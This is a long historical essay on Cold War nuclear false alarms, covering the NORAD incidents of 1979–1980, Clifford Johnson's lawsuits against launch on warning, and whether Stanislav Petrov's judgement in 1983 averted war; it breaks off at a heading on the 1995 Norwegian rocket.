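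New weapons were shortening the time people had to reconsider a warning. After NATO deployed the Pershing II, the Soviet defence minister announced that more Soviet submarines were patrolling off the American coasts. Phillips, a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote in the 1981 article *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* that highly reliable communications between the two countries would reduce the danger. A quick call could explain, for example, why one side's bombers had started their engines.

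### Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, took the argument to court. With support from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. He defined it as any procedure for firing missiles in response to an electronic warning before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun.

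A district court dismissed the case in July 1984 as a political matter, and Johnson appealed. Johnson's lawyer made two main arguments, according to the hearing transcript from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1985). The first was that only Congress can declare war, and a launch on warning would start one before Congress could meet. The second was that the president would be handing a computer a decision that the Constitution gives to a person. The lawyer said Congress could fix the first problem by giving its approval, but not the second.

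The government's lawyer, John Penrose, made little effort to defend launch on warning. He said the issue was whether judges should decide the matter at all, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to black Americans. When he suggested that a nuclear launch would be a military action limited in time, a judge replied that it "would be very limited in time for everyone".

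The judges had doubts about Johnson's case too. One asked whether the Constitution would have made the president wait for bombs to fall at Pearl Harbor before sending up interceptors. That judge also thought that being able to respond quickly might deter an attack.

Johnson lost in November 1985. Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reports that the appeals court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, and that federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. Yet the option had been in the secret war plan for six years, and General Ellis of SAC had testified that it was "an option we have and must maintain", according to Borning. The ruling was defensible because an option is not quite a policy. But no court had examined Johnson's claim that launch on warning created a "substantial probability" of accidental nuclear war. The judges had to treat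 the claim as true for the appeal because the government had not yet answered the complaint.

Johnson filed a second suit, which was still open in early 1987. According to Borning, it alleged that the defense secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability and that there was so little time that subordinates would make the president's decision. This was a better argument than the one about computers, because many officials doubted that a president could decide in time, while there was no public evidence that a machine could order an American launch.

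In 1988 the appeals court again ruled on a challenge to launch on warning, in an opinion by Judge Beezer. A 2015 order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *The Republic of the Marshall Islands v. The United States of America* cites that opinion for the rule that a general fear of nuclear war does not give any particular person the right to sue. This suggests that Johnson lost because the danger he described threatened everyone equally.

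### The case for reliable organisations

Other researchers had studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews. Their high-reliability theory holds that an organisation can run a hazardous system safely if it has backups, trains its people thoroughly and learns from small mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety*, a review of Sagan's book, the anaesthetist Purcell (1999) presents this theory and Perrow's as opposing views and thinks the dispute also matters to hospitals. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson takes a position between the two theories. According to *High reliability organizations*, she studies the same features that worried Perrow but is more confident that engineers can deal with them.

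NORAD had some of the qualities the theory requires. Its routine missile display conferences, nearly seven a day, gave the staff a lot of practice with odd data. NORAD also seems to have learned from its false alarms. It sent up ten fighters during the false alarm of November 1979 and none in June 1980, and it then changed the format of its test messages so that they no longer resembled an attack warning. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people had caught the machine's error.

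Sagan could accept all this and still object that the lessons came late and covered only the most recent fault. He also thought political manoeuvring and even cover-ups had limited what anyone learned. Unlike an aircraft carrier's crew, who can practise landings every day, NORAD's officers practised mainly on alarms that were easy to dismiss.

Normal accident theory and high reliability theory are both hard to refute, because supporters of the first can always say that the accident has not happened yet and supporters of the second can count every near miss as a success. The useful evidence is in the details of each alarm, such as whether the officers had an independent way to check it or were lucky.

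### What thirty years without an accidental war can prove

The defenders' best fact is that no false alarm led to a launch. How much this proves depends on how large a risk it can rule out. If the chance of an accidental war had been the same every year, the chance of getting through the 30 years after Thule opened in 1960 would have been:

| Annual risk | Chance of 30 years without an accidental war |
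|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 97 percent |
| 1 percent | 74 percent |
| 5 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 percent | 4 percent |

The record is therefore good evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year. It is of little use for telling a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, and the difference matters because a risk of 1 percent a year makes war more likely than not within a century. Historians would also tend to find a clean record whatever the risk, because a full-scale nuclear war might have left few of them alive.

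Counting alarms instead of years does not help much. The Senate report lists four threat assessment conferences in 18 months. All four ended safely, but at 95 percent confidence that record is still consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 53 percent in each. Nobody thinks the risk was anywhere near that high, but that is because of what is known about the procedures, not because of the four safe outcomes. The count is also uncertain, because Phillips lists a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980.

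Calculating the risk from the design of the system has the opposite problem, because it can give a very precise figure for the wrong risk. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed launching about 50 Minuteman missiles if infrared satellites detected a massive attack, with the missiles flying unarmed until they received a coded command. He estimated the risk that lightning or electrical noise would imitate that command. Even at 1,000 stray signals a minute, he calculated, this risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. His figure is plausible, since random signals arriving at that rate would match a 20-digit code about once in 190 billion years.

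Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading". Garwin had assumed that the only danger was a random signal. His figure leaves out the chance that a satellite would mistake something else for an attack. That error was more likely to matter under his plan because he would not have waited for radar to confirm the attack. The figure also does not account for the Soviet officers, who would see 50 missiles coming and could not know that they were unarmed.

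If nobody could show that the risk was small, the safer course was to give people more time. Borning discussed Blair's proposal of "no immediate second use", under which the United States would wait 24 hours after a Soviet attack before striking back. A false alarm would be harmless, because by the next day everyone would know that no attack had happened. Borning acknowledged that the American command system might not survive long enough to give the order.

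## Did people catch the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

Officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon recognised every known false alarm of 1979 and 1980 before anyone sent bombers or missiles towards the Soviet Union. Defenders of the warning system took this as proof that human assessment worked, and the surviving documents mostly support them. But some of the alarms were much easier to dismiss than others, and parts of the military kept reacting after officers had decided the data were false.

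The officers also had to hold conferences more often. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about 129 a month in 1979 and 360 a month in the first half of 1980. The 147 conferences on possible threats rose from 6.5 to 11.5 a month. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. The senators gave no reason for the increase, but NORAD held many routine conferences because someone had adjusted a sensor, so new equipment may explain part of it.

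These counts leave out most of the false data that the computers themselves produced. NORAD kept no record of such faults before June 1980, and its spokesmen estimated that they happened two or three times a year.

### Real objects on the radar

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with a real object. On 3 October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo mistook the old rocket body off Oregon for an SLBM. The Pentagon's duty officer caught this false alarm partly by waiting for a second radar. Odom thought that, strictly speaking, the procedure was to start a "NUCFLASH" call instead, to bring in Brzezinski and other senior officials.

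Odom added that PARCS had reported another falling object with high confidence a few weeks earlier. A PAVE PAWS radar later replaced the one at Mount Hebo, but GAO warned that similar errors could happen again because nobody could build a system to cover every exception.

The Soviet training launches from near the Kuril Islands took place on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time. A computer that has only the first part of a missile's track can calculate only a "threat fan", the range of places where the missile might land. The fan narrows as the radar keeps following the missile, so officers can often find out where it is heading by waiting. This time it took five minutes to establish that the missiles were landing on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

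American forces had already begun to react. According to Odom, SAC changed its readiness at 9.30 p.m., two minutes before the conference began, and the president's airborne command post started rolling at 9.32. He thought the officers might have managed without the conference but were prudent to call it.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because test data had got into the computers that handled live warnings. The equipment automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Brown's account, attached to Odom's memorandum, mentions more than 200 SLBMs, while the National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 missiles. Both figures could be right if most of the other missiles were ICBMs.

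This alarm was harder to dismiss than a stray radar track because the scenario had been designed to look like an attack. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that it was false and began the procedures for a mass raid. Within about a minute, they and the officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack.

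In 2020 the Archive published documents on the incident under a heading saying that, after eight minutes, NORAD had concluded "attack was underway". That would contradict Brown on the most important point. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but as the time NORAD took to become confident that *no* attack was under way. The Foundation's version is more likely. If NORAD had believed an attack was under way, the rules would have required a missile attack conference immediately, and Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had ever convened one. The Archive's heading may be missing a "no". The six- and eight-minute figures could be timings of different steps, such as the conference's conclusion and NORAD's formal statement.

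The officers took six minutes to reach their conclusion. A submarine-launched ballistic missile fired from near the coast could reach Washington in 5 to 10 minutes, so in a real attack of this kind the first warheads might have exploded before the officers had finished.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also reacted. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered the forces to a higher alert. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram for briefing NATO allies, repeated this. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft.

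Brown's account deserves more weight because he was writing secretly to the president less than two weeks later. It is still puzzling, because until June 1980 SAC's instructions were to alert the bomber crews on any indication of a missile attack, and Brown did not explain why that had not happened.

### Test data that kept getting through

Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape. The command set up a review board like those that investigate aircraft accidents. The board ran its last test on 14 February 1980 and still could not reproduce the failure. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, General Hartinger, NORAD's commander, could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

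In November, without waiting for the board, Brown told Carter that the Defense Department had made a repeat impossible by requiring anyone connecting the test computer to the live system to warn everyone concerned first.

Test data was nevertheless mistaken for real data twice the following March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, the computer at a new PAVE PAWS radar treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, NORAD was testing the satellite network. All participants had 72 hours' notice, with indicator lights and an open telephone line to remind them that it was a test, but an operator in Australia still put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, blamed someone at an American ground station for giving the operator the wrong order.

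The precautions helped, since the staff recognised both mistakes at once and no forces reacted. But the precautions had not kept test data out of the live system, although Brown had told Carter they would.

### Brezhnev's protest

Four days after the November alarm, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a message from Brezhnev to Carter. Vance (1979), the secretary of state, forwarded it the same day. Brezhnev wrote that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that such errors must be ruled out completely, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was also alarmed by reports that nobody had told Carter, Brown or any other responsible official, and wrote that the world could be on the edge of a precipice without American leaders knowing.

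No warning system could meet Brezhnev's first demand, but his second complaint was harder to answer. The conference rules were meant to spare the president needless decisions by keeping false alarms away from him. They also allowed American aircraft to take off, perhaps while Soviet intelligence watched, before any political leader in Washington knew why.

American officials argued mainly about how sharply to reply to Brezhnev's message. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, wanted a sharp answer. He described the message as the start of a propaganda campaign that might affect NATO's decision, due the next month, on new missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviet concern was natural. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Americans would not worry if a similar Soviet alarm sent a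 dozen planes into the air. He wrote that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He also noted that the procedure for an all-out attack did not include telling the secretary of state.

Shulman lost the argument, and the reply of 4 December called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later, Soviet diplomats answered that Moscow had raised a "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic. Odom had some reason to be suspicious, because the Soviet news agency TASS had taken the same line as Brezhnev within days. But Brezhnev's complaint could still be justified even if it was also useful as propaganda.

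### How zeros became missiles

The false alarms of May and June 1980 came from a multiplexer, a small communications computer that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. It also produced line-test messages, which looked like attack warnings with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing circuit randomly changed some of those zeros to 2s. The errors did not reach every command post or affect the same part of every message.

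One wrong binary digit is enough to do this. In a common code for decimal digits, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010. If that one binary digit fails now and then in a four-digit number, a row of zeros can become 2, 20, 200 or any other mixture of 2s and 0s up to 2,222. Brown listed what appeared on the screens in a report to Carter, Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

| Date | SAC | Pentagon (NMCC) | Alternate centre, Fort Ritchie |
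|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles | None reported | 9,000 missiles |
| 3 June | 2 SLBMs, then 200; later 2,020 ICBMs | 200 SLBMs; later, probably here, 220 ICBMs | None reported |
| 6 June | 2,000 ICBMs | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles |

Most of the numbers fit the explanation, but 9,000 and 6 do not. In the same code 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001, so other binary digits must have been wrong too. Investigators still concluded that a 46-cent chip was at fault, after ruling out tarnish on its pins. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests. Carter wrote an exclamation mark next to that sentence, according to the National Security Archive. The chip was the likely cause, but nobody had fully proved it.

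NORAD's warning screens received their data by a different route, so they never showed the false missiles. When SAC telephoned to ask about an attack, NORAD's staff could truthfully say they saw none. But they could not see what had alarmed SAC, because they had no display of what the multiplexer was sending.

### Thirty-two minutes on 3 June

On 28 May the false numbers disappeared after about six seconds. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The same equipment was still in use at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, when SAC's display showed two SLBMs and, 18 seconds later, 200.

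Less than two minutes after the first false display, SAC's duty controller ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard. Six minutes into the alarm, SAC's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 SLBMs.

Air Force officers told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and different command posts were shown different attacks. At one point a display showed that 220 ICBMs had already landed, when none had.

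Yet the alarm lasted 32 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference and, about ten minutes later, raised it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference also triggered measures to protect the forces, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off.

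Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same arrangement to reproduce the fault, with the lines to the other command posts still connected. Programmers had installed a modification to catch the error if it recurred, but it did not do so in time. That afternoon SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the data, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

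GAO was probably mistaken when it later listed a threat assessment conference for 6 June, which would make five in all. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House note written that day, records that the officers dealt with the alarm below that level, and Hart and Goldwater do not count a conference for that date either.

The two June alarms were much less convincing than the one in November, but SAC's bomber crews started their engines both times. On 6 June they did so because of a fault that NORAD was trying to reproduce. SAC's standing instructions required the alert whether or not its officers believed the data.

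The public heard a milder version. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* quoted Pentagon officials as saying that both June alerts had lasted three minutes before other information showed them to be false. Brown told Carter that the first alarm had gone on for about half an hour. The officials may have meant the time it took to recognise the error, but Brown also wanted to make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

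### Brown's two reports to Carter

Brown's report on the November alarm was much more cheerful than the one he wrote in June:

| | November 1979 | June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone or something had let test data into the live system | The computer hardware or software had failed |
| The equipment | Sound overall, though NORAD's 427M system still had bugs | The failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" |
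| The people | They had acted responsibly and with good judgement | The human safeguards had worked well |
| Overall view | "Considerable reassurance" | A "very serious" situation |

The word "further" suggests that Brown had already lost some confidence in the computers by June, although he had told Carter in November that the events were reassuring. His opinion of the people had not changed, so as he trusted the computers less, his case that the United States was safe depended more on the officers who checked them.

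Brown now also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. The clean record could not show whether this would happen, because nothing had tested whether the people who rejected false data would also recognise a real attack in time. None of the 147 possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted was an attack, so an officer who had dismissed all of them without looking would have made no mistakes.

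### Brzezinski's telephone call

Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official who later ran the CIA, told the best-known story about these alarms in his 1996 memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and find out the targets. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, but one minute before he meant to call President Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

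The date of the call is uncertain. The Archive dates it to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), an article by the head of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), the news agency IPS's version of the same article, gives the November date.

Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, points to November. The hour fits June better, because the alarm on 3 June began at 2.26 a.m. The number 2,200 also contains only 2s and 0s, like most of the false numbers in June, though it does not appear in Brown's list. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) describes another early call, which Odom received on 3 October 1979. Brzezinski or Gates may have combined memories of two or three nights.

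Neither of the main dates fits well. In November, all three calls would have had to happen within about six minutes. A press report in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) also quotes officials as saying that the alarm had not been urgent enough to notify top leaders. The officials may have been hiding the call, as the Archive suspects. But the call would have helped answer Brezhnev's complaint that no responsible official knew of the alarm, and the State Department did not mention it in its briefing for NATO.

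In June, White House staff would normally have joined only for the threat assessment conference. By then the command posts had decided the data were false, so Odom would have had little reason to report an all-out attack.

Brzezinski may well have received a frightening call, but Gates heard the details second-hand, and they are too uncertain to show that the United States was one minute from a decision to retaliate. Even in Gates's account, Brzezinski insisted on confirmation before disturbing Carter, who would still have had to decide what to do.

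### The repairs

NORAD had wanted some of the repairs earlier. Before November 1979 it had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a test centre away from Cheyenne Mountain. The centre cost $16 million and began work on 29 September 1980.

After the June alarms, NORAD added a display of the messages it was sending to the other command posts, and its commander had to release every warning. Technicians inspected more than 3,000 wires and corrected some wiring errors. The Joint Chiefs ordered forces not to move in response to computer data unless information directly from the sensors confirmed the threat.

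Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a short number from each message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the number has 16 binary digits, a randomly garbled message will pass only about once in 65,000 times. But the check can detect only errors that occur after the sender calculates the number. If the multiplexer had changed the zeros before then, the false message would have had a valid check number. NORAD therefore added programs to follow each message through every stage of preparation and compare the result with the original data.

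In the meantime NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This avoided the faulty multiplexer, but NORAD's officers lost some of the displays that helped them assess an attack in detail.

Hart and Goldwater thought the rules for buying government computers had contributed to NORAD's wider problems. The Air Force had to buy computers for missile warning under the same procedures as computers for payroll, and the 427M system, conceived in 1968, came into use only in 1979. The senators wanted an exemption from the rules.

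GAO disagreed, finding that the purchase itself had taken a normal 34 months and that the long delays came afterwards. Eight contractors had worked on the system under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD, and the Air Force had insisted on unsuitable computers. GAO blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. This explanation fits the incidents better, since no purchasing rule had required NORAD to test its lines with messages that looked like an attack. GAO concluded that the alarms of 9 November, 3 June and 6 June could all have been prevented.

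## Did Stanislav Petrov's judgement prevent a war in 1983?

American officers could dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes because they had both satellites and radars to consult. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had only satellites on the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet computer reported missiles leaving the United States. No Soviet radar could check the report for about 20 minutes. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) calls him "the man who may have saved the world". He probably did not prevent a war, because several other people and a slow launch procedure stood between his command post and the missiles, although he could not count on them that night.

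### The night of 26 September

Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the ground station for the Oko satellites. According to General Votintsev, he was an engineer and deputy head of the department that looked after the warning programs.

Shortly after midnight a siren went off and the word "launch" lit up on a large red screen. Petrov told the BBC that the computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest". The siren sounded again for each of four more missiles, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The Sun Journal describes 80 technicians and 40 officers jumping up and looking towards Petrov's post on a mezzanine above the control room. He shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work, though he said his own legs felt like cotton.

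The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But Podvig reports that the operators watching the satellite picture could not see a launch. (The BBC calls them "satellite radar operators", probably a mistranslation.) Petrov telephoned the command post of the warning army and reported that the alarm was false.

Petrov was not sure that the alarm was false. Thirty years later he said the odds had been 50-50. He relaxed only after 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened, because by then the radars on the border should have detected any real warheads.

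The BBC's article says that Petrov decided not to report the launches and so breached his instructions, although it also describes his call to headquarters. Petrov recalled that the rules required him to rely on the computer's results. Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded the satellite unit and arrived soon after the call, writes in Pozdeev's book that Petrov and his crew followed their instructions correctly. Sobinov's version is more likely, although he had a reason to defend his unit. If Ryabikhin is right that operators had a separate channel for disputing an alarm, Petrov used it as intended.

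### Sunlight, software and three days of argument

Everyone who has explained the alarm blames sunlight and a program that could not handle it, but the details differ. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, based their explanation on the positions of the Sun and Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, which was near the highest point of its orbit, over northern Europe. Near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors instead of scattering it in all directions. The computer counted another launch each time another cloud caught the light. Forden, Podvig and Postol say they are guessing that such clouds were present over the Malmstrom missile base in Montana.

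Soviet engineers had chosen to look along the edge of the Earth partly to avoid reflections from clouds. Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service. That is plausible, because the military had accepted Oko the previous December and this was the first autumn equinox since then.

Yevgeny Gavrilin, who took part in the inquiry, gives a slightly different cause. He says the satellite's field of view was crossing the line between day and night, and compares the effect to being briefly dazzled when driving out of a dark tunnel. Votintsev blames a program that was not ready for increased solar activity. According to Podvig, the official commission found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting conditions, a finding broad enough to cover all three explanations.

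Gavrilin describes how hard it was to reach even that much agreement. The satellite was still in orbit, so the investigators had no wreckage and few records beyond its telemetry. Votintsev led the group at Serpukhov-15 and kept it working for three days and nights with very little sleep. He and his officers wanted to show that the designers and the Defence Ministry's purchasing department were at fault, while the designers blamed the crew. Gavrilin, who represented the purchasing department, was only a colonel, but he argued that the programs needed to be refined using a large number of recorded passages between light and dark. Votintsev eventually signed, with great reluctance.

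Votintsev says Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff chaired the whole commission, while Gavrilin names Vitaly Shabanov, a deputy defence minister. Votintsev remembers that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, accepted the report without questions and punished nobody.

Petrov himself believed that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for a system that the military had rushed into service. He received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook. Gavrilin's account partly supports him, since it confirms that the designers wanted to blame the crew. But Petrov's superiors, Votintsev and Sobinov, both said he had acted well.

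Besides repairing the program, the Soviet Union apparently kept a geostationary satellite over the Atlantic as a backup from 1984, according to Forden and his colleagues. This satellite viewed the American missile fields from a different angle, so reflections were unlikely to dazzle both kinds of satellite at once.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov told one interviewer that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", a phrase that Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* quotes. He also gave more specific reasons, and most of them drew on things the computer had no access to or no way of using:

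| Petrov's reason | What the computer had |
|---|---|
| The United States was unlikely to attack out of the blue, even at a tense time | Nothing about politics |
| An American first strike would involve far more than five missiles | The number of missiles, but apparently no rule that made a small number suspicious |
| The system was new, and false alarms were known to happen | A reliability rating, which was "highest" |
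| The operators saw no launch in the satellite's picture | Data from the same satellite, but not the operators' judgement |
| The alarm had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which seemed too good to be true | The same checks, which it counted as confirmation |

The political reason for doubting the alarm was stronger than it may seem. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that Soviet plans assumed a serious international crisis, and perhaps a conventional war, would come before almost any use of strategic weapons. Relations with Washington were very bad in September 1983, but the two countries were not fighting and neither had issued an ultimatum.

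Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was the size of the reported attack. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said. This was a strong argument that the alarm did not signal a full first strike, since five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. It was a weaker argument against a small attack meant to kill the leaders or blind the radars before a larger one. A programmer could also have built the same rule into the computer by requiring more missiles before it reported an attack. The designers of the first American warning radars had accepted a similar compromise.

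The outcome also depended on luck. Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed only five launches. If the clouds had produced hundreds of false launches, the alarm would have looked like the attack he had been trained to expect. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched its missiles by mistake.

Petrov's knowledge of the system would have helped him in either case. A computer can rate how closely a signal matches a missile's exhaust, but that rating is only as reliable as the engineers' list of things that look like missiles. Petrov knew the list was new. He could take a rating of "highest" to mean only that the signal fit the program's criteria, while an officer who knew less about software might have taken it to mean that missiles had been launched.

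RFE/RL adds that ground radars had still not confirmed the launches minutes later. At first, that should not have reassured anyone, because the radars could not yet have seen real missiles. The missing picture was better evidence because it was available at once, but it depended on the same satellite as the alarm.

### The case that he averted a war

Some evidence supports the belief that Petrov prevented a war. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior members of the Soviet intelligence services, military and Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983. In one document, a speech to the KGB, Yuri Andropov said that its main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. By September 1983 Andropov was leading the country, and Soviet fighters had shot down the Korean airliner less than four weeks before the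 alarm.

A frightened leader could also have acted faster than the procedure intended. Nothing physically stopped the leadership from sending the preliminary command and then ordering a launch before any explosion, and some of the officers Hines interviewed said they preferred to launch early. Perimeter was not yet on duty, so leaders who feared for their survival had less assurance that anyone else could retaliate.

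Petrov thought that a different officer would have confirmed the alarm. He told the BBC that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders. Confirmation from the satellite station would have made the alarm more convincing to everyone higher in the chain of command. Petrov remembered thinking that "nobody would be able to correct my mistake if I had made one".

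Petrov may have underestimated his colleagues. Podvig writes that many operators considered the warning system unreliable and tended to interpret odd signals with that in mind. The visual operators had also failed to find a launch, so another duty officer would have heard the same doubts from the crew.

### Podvig's reply

Podvig admires what Petrov did but thinks people have exaggerated the danger. He says the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain to the General Staff, regardless of Petrov's wishes, and Petrov's assessment followed by the same route. Three higher command posts, those of the warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, still had to judge the warning. Podvig has found no sign that any of them was ready to treat it as real, and he thinks they would probably have rejected it without Petrov's help. If they had believed it, under the normal procedure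 they could have obtained at most the preliminary command from the leadership, and everyone would then have waited for explosions that would not have occurred.

People who were closer to the events dispute the first part of this. Votintsev writes that Petrov kept the false information from reaching even the warning army's command post. Sobinov, who was at the station that night, says it did reach the command post and that Petrov then reported it as false. Gavrilin says the system kept the alarm from reaching the country's main command posts. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list on the website GlobalSecurity.org, agrees with Gavrilin. Forden and his colleagues lean towards the opposite view, because Petrov's account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information.

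The alarm almost certainly reached the warning army, since Sobinov is the best witness for that first step. How much further it went is uncertain. Podvig's reading fits what he knows of the automatic links, but he infers it from how the system usually worked. Gavrilin sat on the inquiry, but he wrote decades later about a system he had helped to buy.

In neither version was Petrov the last safeguard against a launch. If Podvig is right, the alarm reached the General Staff and the officers there did not act on it. If Gavrilin is right, Petrov may deserve more credit for stopping the alarm early, but it would still have had to pass through several more steps to reach anyone who could order a launch.

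Podvig's claim that the higher posts would have rejected the alarm is harder to judge. He has found no evidence that they were preparing to accept it, but he has also found hardly any documents on Soviet false alarms. The number of posts is not very reassuring by itself, since they all relied on the same computer's output. The warning army also controlled the radars, but these could not have checked the alarm until late in the supposed missiles' flight. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the officers above him would also have had to go against his judgement to reject it.

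The last part of the argument is the strongest, because it does not depend on those officers being wise. To start a war over a false alarm, Soviet leaders would have had to abandon their own procedure on the evidence of a satellite system that had been in regular service for less than a year. The same procedure also limited the harm Petrov could have done by dismissing a real attack. His report might have left the leaders less time to respond, but the radars would have detected the missiles about ten minutes before impact, and the surviving forces could still have retaliated.

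So a war that night was unlikely even without Petrov, though nobody can reliably estimate the probability. His call made it even less likely, because it gave his superiors a reason to doubt the alarm when radar could not help them check it. Even a preliminary command would have been dangerous if the leaders believed that missiles were on the way.

### Alarms that other officers caught

The best test of Podvig's confidence in the higher command posts is what they did with other false alarms. The list on GlobalSecurity.org gives several, with more technical detail than Podvig but without references:

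| Date | What caused the alarm |
|---|---|
| January 1978 | A simulated attack at the Irkutsk radar, during preparations for a Party official's visit |
| July 1978 | A real Chinese test missile, which the program briefly treated as an attack |
| March 1979 | A practice trajectory left connected to a backup computer |
| April 1980 and December 1982 | Radio noise from the Sun |
| August 1981 | Equipment on a Soviet satellite, which jammed the Murmansk radar |
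| September 1985 | A Soviet test missile flying unusually high, at 4,000 kilometres |

The closest parallel to Petrov's alarm is the false warning of a Chinese attack in January 1978, which reached the General Staff. The warning army cancelled it only about seven minutes before the supposed impact, so it may have stood for many minutes, yet nobody began the procedure for a retaliatory launch. This supports Podvig's view, but an attack from China may have seemed less believable than one from the United States, and the officers in 1978 could telephone the radar site and learn what its commander had done.

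The Chinese test missile in July was heading for a point in the Taklamakan Desert, inside China but near the Soviet border. To save computer memory, programmers had given the protected area a simplified outline that did not match the real Soviet border. The program reported a missile attack and took 25 seconds to correct the error. In March 1979 a crew was testing the backup computer with the path of a missile from an American base to a Soviet city. They switched the computer to live operation without hearing anyone confirm that the test path had been disconnected.

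An officer could resolve most of these errors by waiting or asking a colleague. Petrov's case was harder to resolve because his crew had looked for a fault and found none.

The mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s tested officers differently, since it came from above and told them to act. About thirty command posts received it, and only one, a division's, obeyed. This is good evidence that Soviet officers did not obey machines blindly, and it counts against Petrov's belief that professional soldiers would have passed on the 1983 alarm.

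But it also shows how much depends on the arrangement of the posts. Suppose that each officer has a 1 in 30 chance of accepting a false message. If thirty officers receive it and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (29/30)³⁰ ≈ 64 percent

A warning of attack had to pass through several posts in a row, which is the safer arrangement. If each of three posts has a 1 in 30 chance of accepting a false warning, and they judge independently, the chance that all three accept it is (1/30)³, or 1 in 27,000. The real chance in 1983 was much higher, because the posts shared the same satellite data and heard each other's opinions.

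### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

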